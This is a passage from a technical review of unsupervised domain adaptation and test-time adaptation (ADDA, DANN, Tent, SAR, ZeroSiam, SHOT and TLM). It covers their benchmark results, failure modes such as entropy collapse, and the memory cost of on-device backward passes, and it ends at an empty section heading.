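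ADDA did better than gradient reversal on the three digit shifts that Tzeng and colleagues tested. From USPS to MNIST, both sets of handwritten digits, its accuracy was 90.1%, compared with 73.0% for gradient reversal and 57.1% without adaptation. From SVHN to MNIST, it was ahead of gradient reversal by only about two percentage points. On a much larger shift, from colour photographs to depth images of 19 kinds of object, ADDA raised accuracy from 13.9% to 21.1%, while training on labelled depth images gave 46.8%. Accuracy on the counter class rose from 2.9% to 44.7%, but three classes that the unadapted model never recognised stayed at zero.

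These methods have settings such as w, and a developer without target labels cannot choose them by measuring target accuracy. A benchmark that chooses them that way makes adaptation look easier than it is. For the Amazon reviews, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a model on the source, used it to label target data, trained a second model on those pseudo-labels and tested it on held-out source labels. They kept the settings with the lowest error. On the raw word counts, DANN then averaged 76.3% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the same network without alignment. On the autoencoder features, the averages were 81.3% with alignment and 80.3% without.

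The larger image gains probably don't come from tuning on target labels either, because Ganin and colleagues used one untuned schedule for w and chose the learning-rate schedule partly to get low error on the source. The difference between the review and image results suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task and the features.

A more recent test across recording devices supports this. In *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification*, Dileep, Sharma and Rajan (2026) trained models to recognise ten kinds of place, such as a park or a metro station, from recordings made with one device. They then adapted the models to five other devices, two real and three simulated. The table gives accuracy averaged over these five target devices.

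| Network | No adaptation | DANN | CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaSST, a pre-trained transformer | 63.9% | 72.0% | Did not converge |
| DcaseNet, a pre-trained convolutional network | 56.7% | 69.7% | 70.4% |
| Small convolutional network trained from scratch | 24.5% | 31.5% | 38.2% |

Some failures are not visible in the averages. On the small network, DANN lowered accuracy from 24.9% to 20% on one simulated device and from 23.7% to 18% on another. With the transformer, CDAN's label classifier collapsed, which Dileep and colleagues link to the method's reliance on predicted classes. They list their learning rates but don't explain how they chose them, so the gains may be larger than a developer would get without target labels.

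### Why indistinguishable features are not enough

A low source error and perfectly aligned features can still leave a high target error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with a single input x:

- Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0. The correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 otherwise.
- Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 otherwise.

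A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can do better than chance. But the labels are now reversed, so a feature above ½ means 1 in the source and 0 in the target. For any given feature, a classifier's output is right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its source and target error rates therefore sum to 1, and a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

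Before alignment, the problem was a covariate shift, and one classifier could handle both domains. Alignment turned it into a concept shift, in which the same features have different labels in the source and the target. In the Ben-David bound, the divergence fell to 0, but λ, the lowest combined source and target error of any single classifier, rose from 0 to 1.

A difference in class proportions causes errors even without such a reversal. Suppose that 50% of source cases and 90% of target cases are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier labels the same fraction r of cases positive in each. Its source error is at least |r − 0.5| and its target error is at least |r − 0.9|, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4. This limit applies to every classifier, whereas the earlier example of cats and dogs assumed one with no source errors.

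Partial alignment lowers the minimum combined error. If the best possible domain classifier has an error of ε, the rates of positive answers in the two domains can differ by up to 1 − 2ε. With ε at 40%, they can differ by 0.2, and the minimum falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Training until the domain classifier can only guess is therefore harmful when the class proportions differ.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general result:

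source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)².

Here d_labels and d_features are the Jensen–Shannon distances between the domains' label distributions and feature distributions. Each ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The result applies when d_labels is at least as large as d_features. In the example with 50% and 90% positives, it gives a minimum of only about 0.07. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always the tightest possible. It also holds when each domain has its own feature extractor, as in ADDA.

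In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class proportions differ, DANN's target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then gradually fell, even as source accuracy kept rising. They attribute the fall to over-training the alignment. Ganin and colleagues also saw a slight decline on Office-31, but the decline was much larger when they switched off the domain classifier. Some of the fall on the digit datasets may therefore be ordinary overfitting to the source.

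### Replies to the impossibility result

Alignment can fail for these reasons, but that does not mean it usually will. Adversarial training does not favour the reversed labels in the first example, and an extractor that starts from source-trained features often keeps the classes in roughly the right places. The second limit disappears when the source and target have the same class proportions.

When the source and target have different class proportions, the developer can reweight the source data before aligning. In the example, each positive source case gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each negative case gets 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The weighted source is then 90% positive, and perfect alignment no longer forces any errors.

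This requires an estimate of the target proportions without target labels. Suppose the classifier answers "positive" for 90% of positive source cases and 20% of negative ones. If it answers "positive" for 83% of target cases, the share q of true positives satisfies

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.83,

which gives q = 0.9. The calculation assumes pure label shift, where each class looks the same in both domains. If fog reduced the classifier's success on positive cases from 90% to 70%, it would answer "positive" for only 65% of target cases, and the estimate would drop to 64%. Reweighting based on it would remove only part of the mismatch.

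Zhao and colleagues cite methods that can correct both kinds of change if the change in each class's appearance follows a known mathematical form. According to them, another 2019 paper, *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, gives a bound that accounts for the information an extractor loses when it maps different inputs to the same feature.

### Adversarial adaptation after deployment

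Adversarial training is much harder to run on a deployed device than on a server. The device needs a domain classifier, as well as source data or a substitute to compare with the target. A classifier with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, as in many of Ganin and colleagues' image experiments, would have about 3.1 million parameters when attached to a ResNet-50 and take up about 13 megabytes, not counting gradients and saved activations. The classifier and the network being adapted must also improve at compatible rates, and Wulfmeier, Bewley and Posner (2017) note in *Incremental Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Continually Changing Environments* that the method tends to need an extensive search for good settings.

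Wulfmeier and colleagues remove the need to store source data. Before deployment, they train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into artificial source features. During deployment, the domain classifier learns to tell these artificial features from real target features, while the target extractor learns to produce features that the classifier can't tell from the artificial ones. The generator plays the same role as the stored means and covariances in TTT++, but it can represent more complicated distributions.

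Wulfmeier and colleagues' method also breaks a large shift into smaller ones. As daylight fades, the target extractor adapts to each new condition, starting from its parameters for the previous one. They tested this on finding drivable road in images taken from a car, with labels only for the morning images. The figures are mean average precision on night images, where 100 is perfect.

| Adaptation | With source data | With generated features |
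|---|---|---|
| None | 76.27 | |
| Directly from morning to night | 78.67 | 77.12 |
| In steps through the day | 80.21 | 79.37 |

Stepwise adaptation with generated features beat direct adaptation with real ones. The generator was less useful on milder shifts. In the evening it gained only 0.26 points, compared with 1.93 with real source data, and at midday it left the model slightly worse than no adaptation. Each update took 29 minutes on a desktop graphics card, or 26 with real source data, which is too slow for sudden changes such as street lights turning on.

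*FRuDA* (Gan, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) divides adversarial alignment between devices that cannot share raw data. The target device adapts with a collaborator, which may be the labelled source or another device that has already adapted. The collaborator first sends a copy of its feature extractor to initialise the target's. Each device then keeps its data and extractor to itself, along with its own copy of the domain classifier. The devices exchange only the domain classifier's gradients, once every few steps. Between exchanges, both copies of the classifier apply the most recently shared gradients, so they remain identical.

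On a speech task with four microphones, exchanging gradients every four steps instead of every step reduced traffic from 2 gigabytes to 500 megabytes per device. An adapted version of an earlier method that also shared the extractor's gradients needed 25 gigabytes. Even 500 megabytes is a lot for a phone on a mobile connection, and the experiments used data-centre graphics cards in place of the devices.

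Adapting through a chain of devices can bridge a large shift, but it can also pass errors along. Gan and colleagues started from labelled upright MNIST digits and adapted in turn to rotations of 30°, 60°, 330°, 90° and 120°, each time using the previous domain as collaborator. Adaptation from 60° to 330° worked poorly, and its errors carried over to the later domains. At 120°, accuracy fell to 20.7%, below that of the unadapted source model.

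FRuDA avoids this by choosing a collaborator for each target. It estimates the target error from the collaborator's error and the distance between the two domains' features. In the same sequence, it chose 60° as the collaborator for 90°, and 90° for 120°, where accuracy reached 91.7%. Its choices are not always right, and on one sequence of photographs, sketches and other images it averaged 35.5%, compared with 36.4% for always adapting from the labelled source. Gan and colleagues also assume a small test set for measuring each collaborator's error, which a device that has adapted without labels would not normally have.

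## Learning from unlabelled target data by self-supervision

Feature matching and adversarial alignment both need something from the source, whether images, stored statistics or a generator. Once the model is on the device, self-supervised methods compute their loss from the target inputs alone. The loss may come from a task whose answers software can check without human labels, from the uncertainty of the model's predictions, or from labels the model assigns to its inputs.

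### Test-time training with an auxiliary task

Rotation prediction is one self-supervised task. Software rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to identify the angle. To tell that a dog is upside down, the network needs features that detect heads and legs, which also help it classify the image as a dog.

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) uses a network with a shared feature extractor and two branches, one that predicts the class and one that predicts the rotation. The method works as follows:

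1. Before deployment, training on labelled source images lowers the sum of the classification loss and the rotation loss. This changes all the parameters.
2. When a test image arrives, the device makes a batch of randomly altered copies of it and lowers the rotation loss on them. This step changes the shared extractor and leaves the class branch frozen.
3. The class branch predicts from the updated features.
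4. The standard version then discards the update. An online version keeps it as the starting point for the next image.

The update helps only if the two losses agree about how the extractor should change. For a small learning rate η, a step on the rotation loss changes the classification loss by about

−η × (g_rotation · g_class),

where the dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. With gradients of (0.4, 0.2) and (0.3, −0.1), the product is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, so the step lowers both losses. If the second gradient were (−0.3, 0.1), the same step would make classification worse. A device without labels cannot compute the second gradient, so the developer has to choose a puzzle that is likely to agree with the main task. Rotation would be a poor choice for aerial photographs, which have no natural upright position.

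*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaces rotation prediction with a reconstruction task. The method hides some patches of the image, and a decoder predicts their pixels from the visible patches. The loss is the average squared difference between predicted and real pixels. Reconstruction gives far more feedback per image than predicting which of four angles the image was rotated by, but the developer must train and ship a decoder.

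Much of the benefit can come from training on the self-supervised task before deployment rather than from updates on the device. *TTAPS* (Bartler, Bender and colleagues, 2022) uses a clustering task in which differently cropped and coloured copies of one image should fall into the same clusters. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, a ResNet-26 with ordinary training scored 72.9%. Adding the clustering task and a term that ties each cluster to one class during training raised this to 78.9% before any adaptation. Ten gradient steps on 32 copies of each test image then added 1.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-100-C, they added 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs.

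The version with rotation scored 69.0% in the same comparison, lower than the ordinary network, although the two had different training recipes. Judging by these numbers, a single, better training run on a server suits a small device more than ten updates for every image.

### Entropy minimisation

Test-time training cannot help with a model that somebody else has already trained without the extra branch. Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, works on any trained classifier that outputs probabilities and has normalisation layers. Its loss is the entropy of the prediction,

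H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k),

where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of the k classes. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Tent averages it over a batch and takes one gradient step. It changes only the scale γ and offset β of the normalisation layers, less than 1% of the parameters, and recomputes the mean and standard deviation on each batch.

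With two classes, a prediction of (0.7, 0.3) has an entropy of 0.611 nats (using natural logarithms), and a prediction of (0.99, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.056. Moving from the first prediction to the second lowers Tent's loss by 0.555, whether or not the favoured class is correct. The true classification loss falls from 0.36 to 0.01 if the first class is correct, but rises from 1.20 to 4.61 if the second is.

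Tent relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100-C, where entropy also rose with the severity of the corruption. The change in entropy was more weakly related to the change in the true loss, with a rank correlation of only 0.22 across the 75 conditions.

Tent had an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% from recomputing the normalisation statistics alone. On the shift from SVHN to MNIST, one pass through the target data cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%, and 100 passes cut it to 6.5%. Tent did not help on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets made by repeating the original data collection. Their shifts are natural and hard to describe, so results on artificial corruption may overstate how much Tent would help with an ordinary change of surroundings.

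### How entropy minimisation collapses

For two classes, let z be the logit of the first class minus that of the second, and p the probability of the first. The gradient of the entropy with respect to z is −z p(1 − p). Minimising the entropy therefore pushes each prediction further towards the class that is already more probable. The gradient's magnitude is 0.18 at p = 0.7, 0.05 at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 0.5.

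All inputs share the same γ and β, so each update combines their gradients. Suppose a model gives three noisy images probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45 of being a frog. The gradients from the first two images outweigh the third's, and the update raises the frog logit for every image. After a rise of 0.3, the probabilities are 0.76, 0.67 and 0.52. The average entropy has fallen from 0.657 to 0.626, and "frog" is now the more likely label for the third image too. Nothing in the loss stops this from continuing until the model labels every image "frog" with complete confidence, because the entropy would then be 0, the lowest possible.

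Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, observed this collapse in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Tent was stable under moderate Gaussian noise, but under severe noise the gradient suddenly grew and then shrank to almost zero as the model came to predict a single class. The shrinking gradient is consistent with the formula above and means that a collapsed model is unlikely to recover by itself.

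Tent failed under three common conditions: very small batches, mixed corruptions, and images that arrive in class order, as when a camera films one scene at a time. At the highest corruption severity, a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation had 18.0% accuracy without adaptation. With Tent, its accuracy fell to 0.1% on single images (no better than guessing among 1,000 classes), 2.3% on mixed corruptions and 2.1% on images in class order. Part of the drop came from the batch statistics, which become poor estimates in all three cases.

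Networks that normalise each input separately did better, but not reliably. On images in class order, Tent raised the accuracy of a vision transformer with layer normalisation from 29.9% to 47.3%, but lowered that of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation from 30.6% to 22.0%. Group normalisation computes statistics over groups of channels within one image.

### Safeguards in SAR and ZeroSiam

Niu and colleagues traced the collapse partly to noisy images with very large gradients. Capping the gradient is an obvious remedy, but the right cap varies between models and datasets, and a cap low enough to prevent collapse also prevented most of the learning. Their method, SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation), changes γ and β as Tent does, with three safeguards:

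- **Entropy filter.** SAR ignores any image whose entropy is above 0.4 × ln 1000, or 2.76 nats, since uncertain predictions are often wrong and some have large gradients.
- **Flat minima.** From the gradient g, SAR computes a small nudge, 0.05 × g / ‖g‖, that raises the entropy as fast as possible. It then computes a second gradient at the nudged parameters and uses that one to update the original parameters. This favours regions where a bad update does little harm.
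- **Reset.** SAR tracks a running average of the entropy. If it becomes suspiciously low, SAR restores the original γ and β.

The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet-C as Niu and colleagues added the safeguards one at a time, with images in class order.

| Method | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Entropy minimisation alone | 24.6% | 47.6% |
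| With the filter | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| With the filter and flat minima | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| With all three | 37.0% | 58.2% |

SAR failed badly on some corruptions, which the averages do not show. In the main comparison on the ResNet-50, it scored 23.9% on snow and 7.1% on elastic distortion, compared with 40.4% and 18.7% without adaptation. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a follow-up that adds feature regularisation, also reports that the filter and flat minima together were not enough for the transformer on snow and frost.

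Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, object that a filter removes some bad updates but leaves a collapsed model with the best possible score. Their method makes two predictions from the same features. The classifier produces the target prediction from the features directly. It produces the online prediction after an extra linear layer, the predictor, has transformed them. The loss is

H(online) + D(online, target),

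where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two predictions in both directions. The update treats the target prediction in D as a constant. It changes the predictor, γ and β.

At first the predictor returns its input unchanged, so the two predictions agree and D is 0. Suppose both are (0.7, 0.3), and the predictor moves the online prediction to (0.99, 0.01). The entropy falls by 0.555 but D rises to 1.087, so the total loss goes up. Chen and colleagues argue that such a simple layer mostly learns crude shortcuts, such as favouring one class for every image, which D penalises. In their tests the predictor changed faster when the classes arrived in a more unbalanced order, which is consistent with this explanation.

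They also describe collapse as no longer a minimum of the loss, which seems too strong, because both terms would be 0 if both predictions gave all the probability to the same class. The protection against collapse must come from the path that training takes, and Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the entropy stays above some positive value.

The results are better than SAR's. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, averaged over five networks. In the last column, each method adapted only to images that the original model had misclassified and was then tested on all the images.

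| Method | Images in class order | 15 corruptions mixed | One image at a time | Misclassified images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Tent | 30.9% | 14.3% | 33.2% | 21.7% |
| SAR | 38.8% | 39.5% | 37.2% | 33.8% |
| ZeroSiam | 52.9% | 44.2% | 52.5% | 52.0% |

The last column is surprising, because every label the model favoured at the start was wrong. One possible reason is that γ and β can correct a change in the features that all the images share, even when the individual predictions are wrong. ZeroSiam took 193 seconds to process 50,000 images on a desktop graphics card, which was no longer than Tent, while SAR took 382 seconds.

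### Pseudo-labels with a diversity term

Rewarding the model for using all the classes is another way to prevent collapse. SHOT (source hypothesis transfer), from *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020), uses this reward. It freezes the final classifier and trains the whole feature extractor, so it changes far more parameters than Tent. The frozen classifier preserves the source model's class boundaries, and the extractor learns to place target features on the correct sides of them.

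Part of SHOT's loss is

average entropy of the predictions − entropy of the average prediction.

The subtracted term is the diversity term. If two images both receive (0.99, 0.01), each prediction has an entropy of 0.056 and so does their average, so the loss is 0. If one receives (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693, and the loss is −0.637. With the diversity term, confident predictions lower the loss only if they differ between images. *Source Data-absent Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Hypothesis Transfer and Labeling Transfer* (2020), an extended version of the work, describes minimising this loss as maximising the mutual information between the features and the classifier's outputs.

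SHOT then adds pseudo-labels:

1. For each class, it averages the features of all target images, weighted by the probability that each image belongs to the class. This gives one centre per class.
2. It labels every image with the class of the nearest centre.
3. It recomputes the centres from these labels and labels the images again.
4. It trains the extractor with the ordinary classification loss, treating the pseudo-labels as correct.

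The cluster centres can correct some wrong predictions because a misclassified image's features may still lie close to those of other images of the same class. This correction fails if most images of a class start in the wrong cluster.

The diversity term also assumes that the classes are equally common. In the earlier example, where 90% of the target images show dogs and 10% show cats, a perfect and fully confident classifier has a loss of −0.325. An equally confident classifier that labels half the images "cat" has a lower loss of −0.693, so the diversity term favours the same mistake as feature matching.

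### Accuracy with a small stored dataset

The tests of SAR and ZeroSiam used streams of tens of thousands of images, and the models updated while predicting. In BoTTA, Danilowski and colleagues instead tested periodic adaptation with a limited set of stored images. They compared Tent, SAR, SHOT, NOTE (which modifies batch normalisation for each input) and T3A (which adjusts only the classifier and needs no backward pass). They adapted in batches of 64 and then froze the whole model, including the normalisation statistics. Each score is the median of five runs.

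SHOT was the most accurate in most of the tests. On the ResNet-26 with severe Gaussian noise, where the unadapted model scored 26.89%, its accuracy grew with the number of stored images:

- With 64 or fewer, extra images brought no steady improvement, and no other method worked well either.
- With 256, accuracy was 1.74 times that of the unadapted model, or about 47%.
- With 8,192, it was 2.74 times as high, or about 74%.

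On fog, where the unadapted model already scored 60.55%, 8,192 images gave a gain of 1.39 times. Tent and SAR did not improve on the unadapted model with 512 images or fewer, and on Gaussian noise they reached only about 46% with 8,192. 512 images make only eight batches, which may be too few for small changes to γ and β to matter. T3A gave no gain on these severe corruptions.

Adapting on more data did not always raise accuracy. On a vision transformer, SHOT's accuracy fell from 80% with 4,096 noisy images to 72% with 8,192, while Tent's rose to 78.48%, 1.15 times the unadapted accuracy. Danilowski and colleagues did not find the cause. Storing earlier versions of the model to fall back on when accuracy drops would take extra memory.

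The results on PACS were similar. Starting from a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, SHOT reached up to 2.05 times the unadapted accuracy on art, cartoons and sketches, but no method exceeded 1.17 times with 128 images. SAR's best result was 1.06 times the unadapted accuracy.

A user's photographs may cover only a few of the model's classes. When the stored images showed two of CIFAR-10's ten classes, SHOT scored 57.44% on all ten, and it exceeded 70% with nine classes. The number of images also grew with the number of classes, so variety alone does not explain the rise. With two classes, SHOT gained more on the eight absent classes (2.2 times) than on the two it had adapted to (1.3 times). Danilowski and colleagues credit the clustering step with improving the features of the absent classes. The diversity term may also have limited the gain on the two present classes, since it rewards spreading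 their images across all ten labels.

Adaptation failed more clearly when the stored images came from several kinds of corruption, as they would on a phone that saves photographs through a week of rain, fog and sunshine. No method improved significantly on the unadapted ResNet-26. SHOT scored below it, both on the full set of corruptions and on those absent from the stored images. According to Danilowski and colleagues, images from different domains mix in the feature space, and the clustering step gives them wrong labels. PACS was an exception. SHOT performed best there when it adapted to three domains, but it was tested on the same images it had adapted to.

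A single photograph can also have several corruptions at once, such as frost, fog and snow. SHOT's accuracy fell from 79.9% with one corruption to 39.1% with three, though it remained the best method. Danilowski and colleagues count this as a failure of all the methods. But some of the drop must occur because images with three corruptions are harder to recognise, so the drop alone does not show how much adaptation still helped.

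SHOT's accuracy cost little memory on a Raspberry Pi, where its peak use was 1.08 times that of running the model without adaptation.

### Test-time learning for language models

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Any text therefore contains its own correct answers, including the question that a user has just typed. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, train on these questions, without seeing any reference answers. Their method, TLM, lowers the perplexity of the input text:

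perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | earlier tokens)).

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, its perplexity on them is 10, the same as if it had chosen among ten equally likely tokens each time.

TLM trains low-rank adapters (LoRA) and freezes the original parameters. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged. Hu and colleagues found that adapters preserved the model's performance on school mathematics better than training every parameter did.

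Learning to predict questions helps a model answer them only if the gradients for the two tasks agree, the same condition as for the rotation task. Hu and colleagues could check this because they had reference answers for their test data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the dot product was non-negative in 98.75% of 400 batches of 50 question-and-answer pairs. But an average over 50 pairs can hide disagreement on individual questions, and a device would usually receive questions one at a time.

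TLM also selects its training examples, but in the opposite way to SAR. It skips questions with a perplexity below e³ (about 20) and weights the rest in proportion to their perplexity. SAR discards uncertain images because their predicted labels may be wrong. TLM instead trains on the actual next tokens of the question, which are correct even when the model gave them a low probability, so the model can learn more from questions with high perplexity.

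The main test covered four specialist subjects. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B and measure overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. "Offline" means the model trained on all the questions before answering them. "Online" means it updated once every 100 questions as it answered.

| Subject | No adaptation | Tent, offline | TLM, offline | TLM, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
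| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.037 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

Offline TLM improved every score substantially, but the online version kept less than half of the gain in three of the four subjects. The online version made only 1,514 backward passes for 5,000 questions, because many questions dropped below the threshold as the model learned. A copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per parameter gained at least 25% in each subject, which matters for devices that cannot hold the full model.

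Hu and colleagues report an improvement of at least 20% on these subjects, but in their results the finance score for Llama 2 13B rises from 0.238 to 0.276, about 16%. Overlap scores can also rise when answers move closer to the reference answers in wording or style without becoming more accurate.

The gains varied widely on mathematics problems, where answers are either right or wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 77.6% to 91.0% and Llama 3 8B from 76.1% to 80.7%. Llama 2 13B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gained about half a percentage point.

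Chen and colleagues retested TLM on four harder sets of mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B. TLM raised average accuracy from 24.62% to 25.44%, about the same as Tent and SAR (both 25.36%). ZeroSiam reached 28.56%, but much of its lead comes from AIME 2024, a competition set of only 30 problems, of which it solved four instead of one. Its average gain on the other three sets was 1.9 points. Tent did not collapse here as it did on the specialist subjects. Hu and colleagues saw a similar difference with Llama 3 8B, on which Tent lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 0.3 points.

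Later work adds signals from outside the prediction itself. The 2026 survey by Niu and colleagues describes systems that sample several answers to a question and train on the one most samples agree on, and others that check the answers with tools or verifiers. Agreement still depends on the model's own predictions, so a mistake that most samples share would become more frequent after training. Running a generated program can reveal an error even when the model is confident. The survey recommends internal signals that take little compute, such as entropy, for modest shifts, and external feedback where mistakes are serious and the feedback is reliable. A phone classifying photographs taken in fog seldom has such feedback unless it asks its user.

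## What a backward pass costs in memory and time

Most of the methods described so far learn through a backward pass, whereas prediction needs only a forward pass. A device can therefore run a model and still lack the memory to adapt it. *TinyTL* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2020) puts the memory for training MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, at close to 1 gigabyte with batches of 16 images. The Raspberry Pi 1 Model A, an early single-board computer, has 256 megabytes, which is enough to run the network but not to train it.

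### Where the memory goes

Akbulut, Geier and Schlichtmann (2027), in *MemFLoRA*, divide training memory into five parts:

- the weights, which prediction needs too
- the gradients, one number for each parameter that the update changes
- the optimiser state, such as the two running averages per updated parameter that the popular optimiser Adam keeps
- the saved activations
- temporary buffers, the working space for whichever layer is running.

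A larger batch increases the last two parts but does not change the first three. Updating fewer parameters shrinks the gradients and the optimiser state. Whether it also shrinks the saved activations depends on what the backward pass needs from each layer.

Take a linear layer with input a, weights W and offsets b, so that its output is aW + b. The backward pass reaches this layer with g, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, and computes

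gradient for the weights = aᵀg,

gradient for the offsets = g,

gradient for the input = gWᵀ.

Suppose the input a is (2, 3), the layer has a single output with weights 0.4 and 0.1, and g is 0.5. The weight gradient is (1.0, 1.5), the offset gradient is 0.5 and the input gradient is (0.2, 0.05). Only the weight gradient depends on a, so if the input were (20, 30) with the same g, the weight gradient would be ten times as large and the other two would be unchanged.

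The device has to keep each layer's input, a, until the backward pass has computed g for that layer. The backward pass starts at the last layer, and only after the forward pass has finished and produced the loss, so the device has to keep the first layer's input the longest. During prediction, the device can overwrite each layer's input as soon as it has computed the output, unless a later layer also uses that input.

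A convolution applies the same few weights at every position of a feature map, so its input is much larger than its weights. The table shows a 3-by-3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels, a batch of 64 images and 56-by-56 feature maps, stored as 32-bit numbers.

| Part | Count | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 | 0.15 MB |
| Weight gradients | 36,864 | 0.15 MB |
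| Adam's running averages | 73,728 | 0.29 MB |
| Saved input | 64 × 64 × 56 × 56 = 12,845,056 | 51.4 MB |

The saved input takes about 350 times as much memory as the weights. Even for a single image, it takes 0.8 megabytes, over five times as much as the weights. Prediction also needs room for this layer's input and output, about 103 megabytes together, but the next layer can reuse that space. In a chain of ten such layers, prediction still needs about 103 megabytes, while a full update has to save 514 megabytes of convolution inputs.

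### Why fewer trainable parameters may not help

If a normalisation layer follows this convolution and, as in Tent, only its scale γ and offset β change, there are 128 trainable parameters instead of 36,864. But the gradient for γ is the sum of g multiplied by the normalised features, so the device must save those features or the input needed to recompute them. The features are as large as the convolution's output, so saving them takes another 51.4 megabytes. The gradient for β is the sum of g, so it requires no saved features.

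A full update saves the inputs of both layers, so updating only the normalisation layers should take about half as much memory. Published estimates are close to this. For a phone-sized network and batches of 8, Cai and colleagues calculate 391 megabytes for a full update, 192 for the normalisation layers and the classifier, and 31 for the classifier alone. *TinyTTA* (Jia, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) gives 24.0 megabytes for a full update of an EfficientNet with Tent's loss on single CIFAR images, and 13.0 for ordinary Tent. Halving the memory is useful, but it is a small saving given that more than 99% of the parameters are frozen.

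Choosing a compact network reduces training memory by less than it reduces the parameter count. One version of MobileNetV2 has 4.3 times fewer parameters than ResNet-50, but its activations during training are only 1.1 times smaller.

TinyTL instead freezes the weights and updates the offsets, which need no saved inputs. Offsets alone can't change the features much, so Cai and colleagues add small trainable branches beside the frozen blocks. Each branch works on a feature map with half the height and width and fewer channels, and has roughly 1/26 as many activations as the block beside it. On a labelled aircraft-recognition task, TinyTL reached 75.4% accuracy with 37 megabytes of memory. Updating the normalisation layers and classifier reached 68.1%, and a full update reached 86.0%. Larger input images raised TinyTL's accuracy to 82.3% and its memory use to 65 megabytes. These results show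 what the updated parameters can learn from labels, but not how well they would learn from entropy or pseudo-labels.

The activation function also affects the total. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, needs only one bit per number in the backward pass, to record whether the input was negative. For the output of the example layer, that is 1.6 megabytes instead of 51.4. Smoother functions such as the sigmoid need the full values. Akbulut and colleagues point out that standard software typically keeps a full tensor (an array of numbers) even for ReLU, so a program can use more memory than necessary.

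When saved activations are small, temporary buffers can determine peak memory. In *Efficient On-device Transfer Learning using Activation Memory Reduction*, Yoosefi, Mousavi and colleagues (2023) profiled a frozen MobileNetV2 with a small trainable network attached. It saved only 1.9 megabytes of activations per image, but its memory peaked at 5.72 megabytes because one early block needed 5.6 megabytes of buffers for its forward pass. Saving fewer activations would therefore have barely lowered the peak. Removing channels from the first four blocks and retraining cut the peak to 2.02 megabytes and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 65.2% to 64.6%.

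### How far back the pass must run

To update a layer, the device needs the gradient at that layer's output, which it can compute only by working back from the loss through every later layer. Layers before the earliest updated one need no backward pass, so the device can discard their activations as it does during inference. Updating only the classifier therefore takes little memory and time. Tent updates the normalisation layers, and the first of these in a ResNet-50 comes directly after the first convolution, so the backward pass crosses almost the whole network.

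Frozen layers that the backward pass crosses still require compute, and some require memory. A frozen convolution has to compute gWᵀ, which uses its weights but not its input. A ReLU needs the saved signs of its inputs. The memory a frozen batch-normalisation layer needs depends on where its statistics come from. If it uses stored values of μ and σ, it only multiplies each channel by γ/σ and adds a constant, so it saves no activations. If it recomputes μ and σ from the current batch, every input affects every output in its channel, and the backward pass needs the normalised features even though γ and β are frozen. Freezing some of Tent's normalisation layers would therefore save little memory if they kept recomputing their statistics. Other methods save memory by discarding or compressing saved activations.

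### The arithmetic

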